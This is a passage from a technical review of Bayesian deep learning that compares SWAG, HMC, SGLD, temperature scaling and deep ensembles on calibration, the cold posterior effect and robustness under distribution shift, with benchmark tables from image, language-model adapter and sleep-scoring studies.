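Sommer and Rügamer point out that the 2021 study could run only a few chains, each exploring in sequence, and that later work on the same kinds of network relies much more on parallel chains. So far this shift has mainly produced new samplers rather than a new set of reference samples, and comparisons still mostly use the 2021 samples or others made in the same way.

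### The 2021 competition, and where SWAG ranks

The organisers of a competition at NeurIPS 2021 sampled several networks with HMC on hundreds of TPU chips and scored entries by how closely their predictions matched HMC's. According to the competition's website, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), entrants had to use the prescribed network for each problem, and the organisers released the HMC samples afterwards. The table gives the scores of the three winning entries from *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024). MedMNIST is a collection of small medical images. For the regression tasks, the score is a Wasserstein distance, so lower is better.

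| Entry | CIFAR-10, agreement and total variation | MedMNIST, agreement and total variation | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several runs of IVON, a variational method | 78.7%, 0.198 | 88.4%, 0.099 | 0.094 |
| SWAG combined with SGLD | 77.8%, 0.219 | 89.0%, 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3%, 0.210 | 87.5%, 0.107 | 0.116 |

The entry built on SWAG matched HMC best on the medical images and worst on regression. Even the winning entry labeled about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images differently from HMC, so none of these methods matched HMC closely.

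The organisers' report, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), notes that all the winning entries covered several modes of the posterior, and concludes that this is important. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared many methods with the HMC samples for the 20-layer ResNet, on clean CIFAR-10 images and at three levels of corruption. A single SWAG fit had a lower total variation from HMC than a deep ensemble, even though it covers only one basin. Ensembles of IVON fits came closest to HMC, with MultiSWAG just behind. The spread within each basin therefore matters at least as much for matching the posterior as the number of basins. The competition could not separate these effects, because the winning entries covered several basins and also the spread within them.

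This result is the best direct evidence that iterates from constant-rate SGD approximate Bayesian predictions, at least for one network and one data set. Seligmann and colleagues caution that a low total variation between predictions does not permit definite conclusions about the weights. On corrupted images, a close match to HMC is also hard to count in a method's favor, because HMC itself predicts badly there and a method has to share many of its errors to stay close to it.

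### The cold posterior effect

A tempered posterior is "cold" when its temperature T is below 1. At T = 0.1, the likelihood and the prior are both raised to the tenth power, so each training example counts ten times and the variance of a Gaussian prior is divided by ten. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues used a careful SG-MCMC method to sample tempered posteriors of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At T = 1, the model average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, while temperatures far below 1 improved it significantly. They questioned the value of better approximations if the true posterior is poor.

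The cold posterior effect matters for constant-rate SGD because SGD's temperature depends on the learning rate and batch size. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) explains that the noise added in SGHMC vanishes as the temperature T approaches zero, leaving SGD with momentum. In the same limit, the posterior shrinks to points at its modes, which amounts to a deep ensemble. If Wenzel and colleagues are right that cold posteriors predict better, SGD's very low average temperature at ordinary learning rates may help it predict well.

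Izmailov and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiments without data augmentation, and the cold posterior effect disappeared. The usual way of augmenting data makes the likelihood too weak. If training averages the losses on eight versions of each photograph and counts the average as the loss of one example, each version contributes only an eighth of an observation, so the model underfits. Cooling to T = 1/8 restores the full weight of each version. The weak likelihood cannot be the only cause, because Marek and colleagues cite work by Nabarro and others in which the effect persists even when the model treats augmentation in a principled way.

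*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that common priors imply far too much label noise. The labels in benchmarks like CIFAR-10 are so clean that labelling the same images again would add little information. A standard Bayesian network doesn't account for this, and cooling the posterior gives the labels more weight. In Gaussian process regression, the posterior at any positive temperature is the exact posterior under some modified prior, but this equivalence doesn't hold for classification. If a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then at T = 0.5 the likelihood uses their squares, which sum to 0.54, so it is no longer a probability distribution over labels.

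Aitchison makes a related argument about benchmark curation. If an image enters the data set only when three independent labellers agree, the probability of that label is p³, where p is the probability that one labeller chooses it. Each image then counts as three observations, which gives a likelihood with a temperature of one third. Marek and colleagues report this theory and a strong objection to it, which is that HMC showed no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10, even though that data set went through the same curation.

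A poor Gaussian prior should have the most influence when there are few data. Marek and colleagues cite an experiment by Noci and others in which the cold posterior effect grew as the training set shrank. Marek and colleagues also varied the width of the Gaussian prior on a ResNet-20. Networks drawn from a wide prior made very confident predictions, but networks drawn from the posterior at T = 1 had low confidence on the training data whatever the prior's width. Cooling could raise the posterior's confidence to 99% even when the prior's confidence was near 10%, the minimum for ten classes.

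They therefore put a prior on the predictions. For example, a Dirichlet prior with concentration 0.5 makes the predictions 0.99 and 0.01 for two classes about five times as probable as 0.5 and 0.5. Applying this prior directly to the weights gives an invalid posterior, because its density grows without limit as one probability approaches zero. Their *DirClip* prior caps the density, and at T = 1 it nearly matched a cold posterior on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. A large part of the gain from cooling can therefore come from including the belief that the training labels are reliable, which the standard model omits.

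### Where the question stands

Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect remains once these causes are removed. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of it to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and see no flaw in the posterior as a target. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, give more weight to the approximation method. They trained classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, using four families of priors and several approximate methods. Mean-field variational methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. Results for the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a trained network using the local curvature, varied from case to case. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one hardly changed any of the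 temperature curves.

These results are compatible with the HMC study. An accurate sampler may need no cooling on data without augmentation, while a crude approximation that spreads over bad weights predicts better when cooling narrows it. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that found this excess predictive variance in mean-field methods. They did not test SWAG or Langevin samplers, and they fixed the scale of each prior in advance, so their result provides little evidence about how much that scale matters.

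The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies agents that use a Bayesian neural network to learn to play small video games. Colder posteriors went with higher scores, over 50 random seeds at each of five temperatures. Label curation cannot explain this, because the agent gets its training targets from its own play. The agent also starts with very little data, which is when the prior matters most.

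Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method and tune the temperature on validation data before spending effort on simple priors. In SWAG, the covariance scale acts as the temperature. If a scale below 1 performs best on validation data, the cause could be augmentation, clean labels, a poor prior or the error of the Gaussian fit, and the validation result does not show which.

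### Why exact samples can fail on corrupted images

HMC gives weak results on corrupted images. On the *pixelate* corruption, which lowers an image's resolution, the HMC average for the ResNet-20 reached 44% accuracy at the highest severity, compared with 69% for the MAP solution. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trace such failures to weights that the training data do not constrain.

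Handwritten digits in MNIST have a black border, so some pixels near the edge are zero in every training image. In a fully connected network, the weights leaving such a "dead" pixel are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the likelihood and their posterior is the same as their prior. Exact sampling draws each of these weights at random from the prior, whereas the MAP solution sets them to zero, where the prior density is highest.

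Suppose a hidden unit takes input from 60 dead pixels, the prior's standard deviation is 0.45, and fog in a test image raises these pixels from 0 to 0.5. The unit's input changes by a random amount in each HMC network, with standard deviation 0.45 × 0.5 × √60, or about 1.7, but doesn't change in the MAP network. Averaging over many HMC networks doesn't remove the effect of these changes, because common activation functions such as ReLU pass positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If the unit's input was otherwise zero, its average output over the HMC networks rises to about 0.7, while the MAP output stays at zero. In a model linear in its weights, the random changes would cancel and the mean prediction would equal the MAP prediction.

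Dead pixels are an extreme case of a more general problem. If two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every training image, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference follows the prior. When noise makes the two pixels differ in a test image, this difference in weights adds a random contribution in each sampled network. The same happens in convolutional layers when the values within the small patches that the filters process are linearly dependent. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by projecting the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the data. Along components with almost no variance, the HMC weights followed the prior almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along these components hurt the HMC average but barely affected the MAP network.

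On MNIST, a convolutional network sampled with HMC under a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing on brightened and foggy digits, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, made results on brightened digits worse, and barely changed the average over all corruptions. A prior with a small variance along directions in which the training inputs don't vary worked better. With this prior on the first layer, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on most shifts, although it still did worse than the MAP solution on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

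HMC is therefore sampling the posterior as intended in these experiments. The problem comes from the prior, under which large random weights on unused inputs are plausible, and more training data of the same kind cannot correct it. The same problem can appear without any shift when the training set is so small that some combinations of features happen to be constant in it.

### What this means for constant-rate SGD

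Constant-rate SGD avoids the dead-pixel problem because weight decay shrinks any weight the data do not constrain, and no gradient noise spreads it out again. The same behavior makes it a poor posterior sampler. With a weight decay of 0.0005, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, such a weight shrinks to about a third of its value every 2,000 steps, or four epochs at 500 steps per epoch. SWAG then measures almost no variance in that weight, and its draws keep it near zero. Without weight decay the weight would stay at its random initial value, so SGD alone does not provide this protection.

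Langevin samplers lack this protection in principle, because their added noise would eventually give dead weights the spread of the prior. SGLD nevertheless had the best accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the HMC study, so this mechanism does not explain every difference between the methods. The study does show that a method can match HMC more closely than a single SGD network does on clean images and still be much more robust than HMC on corrupted ones. Sørensen and colleagues likewise conclude from this literature that a more accurate posterior need not make a network more robust.

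Good scores are equally weak evidence that a method samples the posterior. In *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, Holodnak and Wollaber trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and finished each run with a few epochs at a small constant learning rate. They built ensembles of up to 16 runs, using either the last iterate of each run or the last ten. Both versions did at least as well as the alternatives, including HMC on the output layer, and clearly better for two of the three networks when the runs had separate random starts. But the two versions had almost identical Brier scores, so the extra iterates added almost nothing. The constant-rate phase had improved each solution without producing the variety that posterior samples would have. They suggest that a larger learning rate might help.

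The posterior depends on the prior, the likelihood and the data, but not on the learning rate or batch size, so a practitioner can test whether a run approximates the posterior by repeating it with a different learning rate. If halving the learning rate visibly changes the averaged predictions after the iterates have settled, at least one of the two runs is not sampling the posterior. Agreement between the runs does not show that they are sampling it, since both can be stuck in the same basin and miss most of the posterior. When the posterior itself is of interest, as in a scientific model whose weights have a meaning, comparison with HMC on a smaller version of the network is a stronger check than any test score.

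## Calibration on data like the training data

Someone who only needs trustworthy probabilities on data like the training data can judge a method by its scores on an ordinary test set, without checking how well it approximates the posterior, and can see whether methods that need less compute score as well. Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG this way when they introduced it in 2019.

### The 2019 benchmark

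They trained VGG-16, PreResNet-164 and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs, three times each, and collected the weights once per epoch after epoch 160. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, they continued training two trained networks for ten epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. SWAG averaged the predictions from 30 draws of the weights. The table gives the ECE, computed with 20 bins. Temperature scaling, explained below, corrects the confidence of a single network.

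| Data and network | SGD | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SGLD | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.187 | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
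| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.019 | – | 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.018 | – | 0.028 |

SWAG was better calibrated than plain SGD in every row, often by a factor of two or more. But it had the lowest ECE of the five methods in only two rows, while temperature scaling had the lowest in five.

SWAG compared least favorably with other methods for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, where SGLD and temperature scaling were both clearly better calibrated. SWAG with a diagonal covariance was also better, with an ECE of 0.024. ECE has no sign, so the table does not show whether SWAG was overconfident or underconfident. The SWA network was probably overconfident, given its large ECE, and the full Gaussian may have overcorrected and made the predictions underconfident. If so, a smaller covariance scale would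 have helped.

The SGLD column is a poor test of Langevin sampling. Maddox and colleagues started SGLD from trained networks, used learning rates between 0.2 and 0.1, and multiplied the added noise by 0.0005 because training otherwise diverged. At these learning rates, minibatch noise is much larger than the added noise in steep directions, as in the two-weight example, so the column reports results for something close to ordinary SGD with predictions averaged over its iterates.

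### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks, divides all the logits by one number τ first:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

This τ acts on the predictions, unlike the temperature of a posterior, which changes the spread of the weights. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at τ = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 2. One chooses the τ with the lowest NLL on labelled validation data. This takes seconds once the logits are stored, and each later prediction still needs only one forward pass.

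Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. It also applies the same temperature to every input. Suppose a classifier with two classes has confidence 0.9 on all photographs, but is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones, and there are equally many of each. Temperature scaling can only replace 0.9 with another value shared by all the photographs, and the best such value is 0.8. The ECE is then zero and the NLL is 0.50, although the confidence is 15 points away from the accuracy on both the sharp and the blurred photographs. A model average whose networks agree on sharp photographs and disagree on blurred ones could give confidences of 0.95 and 0.65, which would lower the NLL to 0.42 and leave the ECE at zero.

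This is the kind of improvement one should hope for from sampling, and ECE cannot detect it. NLL can, and it favours SWAG more.

| Data and network | SGD | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.329 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 0.948 |
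| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.660 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.821 |

SWAG has a lower NLL than temperature-scaled SWA in seven of the eight rows. The margin is large for VGG-16 but under 1% for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and both ImageNet networks.

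Maddox and colleagues count it as an advantage that SWAG needs no validation set, but this holds only if one already knows a good fixed learning rate. They reused the settings of the 2018 SWA study on CIFAR, but anyone with a new network has to search for the rate on validation data, and the same data could be used to fit the temperature τ. One can also combine the two methods by fitting τ to SWAG's averaged predictions, but Maddox and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to single networks.

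### Averaged weights and sampling

In the table, the change in NLL from SGD to SWA shows the effect of averaging weights, and the change from SWA to SWAG shows the effect of sampling around the average. Averaging accounts for 52% to 73% of the total reduction in NLL in six of the eight rows. The exceptions are the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, where sampling made NLL slightly worse, and ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where sampling accounted for 93% of the reduction.

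Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from averaging the weights. On CIFAR-100, SWA added 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points to SGD's accuracy, and sampling then changed it by less than half a point. On ImageNet, SWA added 0.8 points on one network and 0.5 on the other, but part of that may come from ten extra epochs of training that the SGD networks did not get.

Averaging weights does not reliably improve calibration. SWA had a higher ECE than SGD for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet-152, even though its NLL was lower in both cases. Practitioners who use SWA alone therefore get a more accurate network but still need to correct its confidence.

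On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, temperature scaling achieved 73% to 96% of the NLL reduction that sampling achieved from the same SWA network. On CIFAR-10, it achieved 23% with VGG-16 and 47% with PreResNet-164. So on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, most of the gain from the 30 draws came from a general reduction in confidence, which a single fitted temperature can also provide. At most the rest came from the draws' ability to tell hard inputs from easy ones.

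The same split appears in language modelling with recurrent networks. Maddox and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per word, on two standard collections of text. On Penn Treebank, a strong earlier averaging method reached 58.8, SWA 56.7 and SWAG 56.3. On WikiText-2, they reached 65.6, 65.0 and 64.1. Sampling lowered the NLL per word by about 0.008 on the first and 0.014 on the second, but required 30 networks per prediction. On the six small regression tasks, SWAG's log-likelihood differed from plain SGD's by less than SGD's own variation between data splits.

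### One SWAG run against several networks

Maddox and colleagues also compared SWAG with deep ensembles, using PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. SWAG with a single training run had an NLL of 0.660, between the 0.692 of an ensemble of three SGD networks and the 0.648 of an ensemble of five.

The ensemble of three was more accurate than SWAG, at 82.1% against 79.9%, so its higher NLL must come from poorly calibrated probabilities. Its members were ordinary SGD networks, which are badly overconfident on this task, and averaging three of them removed only part of the overconfidence. Even a single SWA network with temperature scaling had a lower NLL, at 0.677. An ensemble with a fitted temperature would be a fairer comparison and, given its accuracy, would probably have beaten SWAG.

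The saving also applies only to training. SWAG used 30 forward passes per prediction, while the ensembles used three and five, so an ensemble may take less computation overall if the model serves many predictions. The comparison covers only one network design on one data set.

### How much the small differences mean

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE above zero on a finite test set, because accuracy and confidence differ by chance. If such a classifier put 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the top bin, where it is right 99% of the time, and spread the rest evenly over the thirteen bins between 0.30 and 0.95, its expected ECE would be about 0.005. SWAG's ECE of 0.005 for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-10 is therefore as good as this test can show, and the differences between 0.008 and 0.009 for the Wide ResNet are too small to be meaningful.

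The choice of bins adds further uncertainty. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) computed ECE in four ways, using 10, 15 or 30 bins of equal width or with equal numbers of predictions, for four Bayesian networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For some networks, the highest ECE was about a third above the lowest. But the ranking of the four networks stayed the same on each data set, because most of the gaps between them were larger. Binning is therefore unlikely to explain why SWAG beat SGD in 2019, but it could change the order of methods whose ECEs are within about a third of each other.

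The small number of runs is also a weakness. Each CIFAR figure is a mean over three runs, and the ImageNet figures have a standard deviation of zero, presumably because each network had one run. The 5,000 ImageNet images used for tuning came from the test set. Maddox and colleagues wrote all the CIFAR baselines themselves, but they tuned the dropout rate, the scale of the Laplace approximation, τ and the SGLD schedule on held-out images.

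### Small networks trained from scratch

Researchers who later used SWAG as a baseline had an incentive to show that their own methods did better. Toure and Stephens write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learn a distribution over those matrices. They compared this low-rank network with SWAG and other methods on film-review sentences from SST-2 and on predicting deaths in intensive care from 44 clinical measurements in the MIMIC-III data. The table gives the NLL, averaged over four runs for SST-2 and five for MIMIC-III.

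| Task | Plain network | SWAG | Low-rank Bayesian network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.490 | 0.556 | 0.527 | 0.434 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.284 | 0.359 | 0.433 | 0.300 |

SWAG was worse than the plain network on both tasks, probably because of a lack of tuning. Toure and Stephens collected weights for 20 epochs and used a covariance of rank 20 and hundreds of draws, but they describe no search for the fixed learning rate. They did use trial runs to choose the rank of their own method. In the 2025 study of ensembles, which tried 21 learning rates, SWAG did slightly better than the starting network on SST-2. Without a search, 20 extra epochs of training can easily make a small text classifier more overconfident.

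SWAG is also judged partly by storage, since it keeps 208 million numbers for the film-review model and the low-rank network keeps 1.5 million. Of the two calibration measures on this task, SWAG had the better ECE (0.111, against 0.166 for the low-rank network), but the low-rank network had the better NLL.

The intensive-care results are little help in judging any of the methods. About 8.4% of the patients died, so predicting a risk of 8.4% for every patient would give an NLL of 0.288. Only the plain network did better, and only slightly. SWAG still ranked patients well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 92% of the time, as did the plain network. The probabilities must therefore be systematically off, and refitting their scale and offset on held-out patients would probably change the scores far more than the choice of Bayesian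 method does.

The third task was forecasting air pollution in Beijing. SWAG's prediction intervals were very wide and contained 97% of the outcomes. The low-rank network's intervals contained 79%, and those of a five-member ensemble contained 31%. For SWAG, Toure and Stephens used the total predictive variance, which includes noise in the outcome itself. The ensemble's 31% suggests that its intervals covered only the disagreement between its members, in which case its coverage isn't comparable with SWAG's.

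### Forecasting models

Outcome noise also explains much of Yadav and colleagues' result with SWAG as a forecasting baseline. Their method, stochastic attention, leaves a trained transformer unchanged and randomises its attention weights at prediction time, so that repeated passes give different forecasts. They fitted SWAG to low-rank adapters on two pretrained models, one for weather and one for time series, and to small transformers trained from scratch on eight regression data sets.

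On the regression data, SWAG's nominal 90% intervals contained 96% of the outcomes in the data set the transformer predicted best and 26% in the one it predicted worst. The coverage of stochastic attention's intervals fell from 89% to 36% over the same two data sets. This is probably because the draws leave out noise in the outcome, a problem that also affects the weather forecasts. The omission matters most where prediction is hardest.

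Yadav and colleagues chose the one setting of their method, stochastic attention, by matching the spread of its forecasts to held-out errors, but they did no such tuning for the unscaled SWAG in their main comparison. The fair comparison is with the version of SWAG whose forecasts they stretched around their mean by a factor fitted on the same held-out data, which is the regression counterpart of temperature scaling.

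After this correction the results are mixed. On the five noisier regression data sets, the intervals of SWAG and the other rescaled baselines contained 89% to 93% of outcomes, close to the 90% target, while those of stochastic attention contained only 36% to 79%. On the time-series model, rescaling also brought coverage close to its 95% target, but SWAG's intervals were on average 3.7 times as wide as those of stochastic attention. Rescaling widens every interval by the same factor, so it corrects the overall coverage but doesn't widen the intervals more for the more uncertain forecasts.

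They also tested whether a larger covariance scale would improve SWAG's calibration on the weather model, trying seven values from 1 to 64. The share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals rose from 9% to 60%, and the unevenness of the ranks fell from 0.215 to 0.116, where 0 is perfectly even. They conclude that poor tuning doesn't explain the narrow spread. But calibration was best at the largest scale they tried, and they used the same training run throughout, so the sweep doesn't show whether a higher learning rate or a longer collection phase would help. Forecast errors were smallest at a scale of 16 and larger at 64, so the best calibration came with some loss of accuracy.

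### Adapters on language models

Fine-tuning a large language model on a few thousand questions makes it very overconfident. In the adapter study by Onal and colleagues, SWA increased this overconfidence and sampling with SWAG mostly corrected it, so averaging and sampling contribute differently to calibration here than they do in image classifiers.

Two 2026 studies compare other posteriors over adapters on the same six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues) fine-tunes Llama-2-7B with three random seeds, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues) uses Llama-3.1-8B. The table averages each study's results over the six sets. BLoB learns a Gaussian over part of the adapter during fine-tuning. The last row is each study's own method. Lin and colleagues learn a more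 flexible distribution over the adapter, and Zhang and colleagues use random switches that turn parts of it on and off.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, ECE and NLL | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE and NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.180, 1.42 | 0.121, 0.73 |
| Average over checkpoints of one run | 0.152, 1.06 | – |
| Deep ensemble | – | 0.102, 0.56 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064, 0.60 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 0.048, 0.57 | 0.055, 0.78 |
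| BLoB | 0.051, 0.53 | 0.047, 0.43 |
| The group's own method | 0.050, 0.56 | 0.041, 0.43 |

On Llama-2-7B, temperature scaling achieved about 90% of the largest reduction in NLL, with no extra passes per prediction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it had the lowest ECE of all nine methods, 0.046 compared with 0.092 for the method of Lin and colleagues. Averaging over checkpoints, the method in the table most similar to constant-rate SGD, helped much less. It changed neither ECE nor NLL on ARC-Challenge, presumably because the checkpoints were nearly identical or shared the same overconfidence.

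When Lin and colleagues moved to written solutions of mathematics problems, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single factor, lowered NLL less than the Laplace approximation or their own method did. For a 14-billion-weight model, NLL was 2.17 without correction, 1.96 with temperature scaling, 0.81 with the Laplace approximation and 0.51 with their method. For a 30-billion-weight model, the corresponding figures were 1.10, 1.02, 0.90 and 0.72.

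Neither group includes SWAG in its main comparison, so we can't rank it from these numbers. Both tables also contain signs that their rows are not strictly comparable. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, yet Lin and colleagues list 67% with it and 68% without it on the smaller version of WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, so the two rows must come from different networks. They also trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. On the same set, the ordinary adapter had an NLL of 2.75 at 68% accuracy, so when it was wrong it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.0002. A network trained with label smoothing is unlikely to be that overconfident, so the baseline was probably trained without it, and some of the gain they credit to their posterior may come from the smoothing.

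Zhang and colleagues' results for the Laplace approximation are doubtful. On ARC-Easy they report an accuracy of 91%, an ECE of 0.053 and an NLL of 1.04, more than twice the NLL of the ordinary adapter. Predictions that accurate and well calibrated could have such a high NLL only if the errors were extremely confident, and the Laplace approximation normally makes predictions less extreme. The ECE and the NLL may come from different versions of the method. The results for the deep ensemble are more believable. The ensemble lowered NLL from 0.73 to 0.56 but barely changed the ECE, which fits the 2019 results for image ensembles, where averaging overconfident networks left much of the overconfidence in place.

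## Performance under distribution shift, and the gain from several runs

Most of the scores so far come from test data that resemble the training data. In use, a network often receives different data, such as recordings from another laboratory or photographs from a new camera, and its accuracy and calibration usually both get worse. A temperature fitted on ordinary validation data corrects little of this. Model averaging can help more if the networks make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and the most reliable way to get such networks is to train several times from different random starts.

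### Why one run stays in one basin

To check whether two trained networks share a basin, one can compute the loss along the straight line between their weights. The networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low, and separated by a barrier if it rises in the middle. In the toy network with output ab, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the data, but halfway between them the output is 0 and the loss exceeds its minimum by 0.5. With the earlier settings (η = 0.1, σ² = 0.1, B = 100), the iterates around (1, 1) have a standard deviation of about 0.007 in the direction of the barrier. The top of the barrier is 1.4 away, so SGD would have to move about 200 standard deviations to cross it.

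According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), networks trained from different random starts reliably end in different basins. But copies of one network made after a certain point early in training end up linearly connected, even if they see the data in different orders. Finishing such copies separately therefore saves computation but gives up most of the variety. Methods that find several solutions in sequence have to push the weights through regions of high loss to leave a basin.

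Averaging networks from different basins helps only if the networks compute different functions, and the toy network's two valleys give the same output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks' predictions directly. Networks from different points in one training run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart, while networks from separate random starts made clearly different ones. None of the methods they tried for sampling around a single run produced as much variety at the same accuracy.

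Suppose a predicted probability varies with standard deviation 0.2 between basins and 0.1 between draws within a basin. Averaging S draws from each of M basins then leaves an error of √(0.2²/M + 0.1²/(MS)). The error is 0.20 for thirty draws from one basin, 0.071 for one draw from each of ten basins, and 0.064 for thirty draws from each of ten basins. The last option takes 290 more forward passes than the second but reduces the error only slightly.

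### Deep ensembles as model averages

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks from separate runs. Researchers at first treated it as a rival to Bayesian methods, but Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that it is a form of BMA that represents each basin by a single point. They tested this on a small regression problem, using 200 HMC chains to get nearly exact predictions. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to these predictions, and got closer as they added networks. Predictions from a Gaussian fitted in one basin by variational inference were far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it did not help.

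They also proposed MultiSWAG, which fits SWAG to each of several independent runs and averages predictions over draws from all the fits. A variant, MultiSWA, keeps only the mean of each fit, so each prediction takes less computation. They tested both on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, using a 20-layer network and 20 draws per SWAG fit. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG had a much lower NLL than a deep ensemble, even with many runs. On mildly blurred images, its advantage was largest when there were few runs. MultiSWA also beat the ensemble, so part of the gain came from averaging weights rather than from sampling.

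Both methods weight every run equally, not by the posterior probability of its basin. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tested whether unequal weights would predict better by fitting the weights to validation data for ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The fitted weights were almost exactly equal. This justifies equal weights for prediction, but doesn't show how much posterior probability each basin holds.

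### Sleep recordings from other laboratories, genotypes and species

Blurring a photograph by computer only crudely imitates the changes that networks encounter in practice. Sørensen and colleagues tested nine approximate Bayesian methods on natural shifts in sleep scoring, the task of labelling every four-second window of a recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

They trained on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice and tested on 36 more of the same kind. To test under distribution shift, they used five other groups of recordings: 28 from mice with narcolepsy, 10 from ordinary mice in two other laboratories, 4 from mutant mice in another laboratory, and 8 from rats. The four external groups (all but the narcoleptic mice) also had a different second electrode, on the surface of the brain instead of deep inside it. The researchers used two networks, the convolutional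 U-Sleep and the convolutional-recurrent CNN-GRU, each with about a million weights.

The table gives the log predictive density (higher is better). The figures under distribution shift are averages over the five groups. Training is given in multiples of one ordinary run and excludes the hyperparameter search.

| Method | Training | Passes per prediction | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
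|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network (MAP) | 1 | 1 | −0.186 | −0.481 | −0.161 | −0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | −0.185 | −0.460 | −0.157 | −0.396 |
| SWA | 1.1 | 1 | −0.141 | −0.435 | −0.135 | −0.396 |
| SWAG | 1.1 | 30 | −0.138 | −0.376 | −0.137 | −0.361 |
| SGLD | 2.5 | 30 | −0.152 | −0.362 | −0.143 | −0.375 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 | −0.142 | −0.299 | −0.141 | −0.347 |
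| MultiSWA, ten runs | 11 | 10 | −0.133 | −0.315 | −0.133 | −0.382 |
| MultiSWAG, ten runs | 11 | 300 | −0.133 | −0.311 | −0.136 | −0.352 |

Gains were small on familiar data and larger under distribution shift. For U-Sleep, the best method raised the macro F1 score, which averages performance over the three sleep stages, from 89.7 to 91.9 on familiar recordings and from 76.0 to 82.5 on shifted ones. For CNN-GRU, the gains were 1.4 points on familiar recordings and 2.6 on shifted ones.

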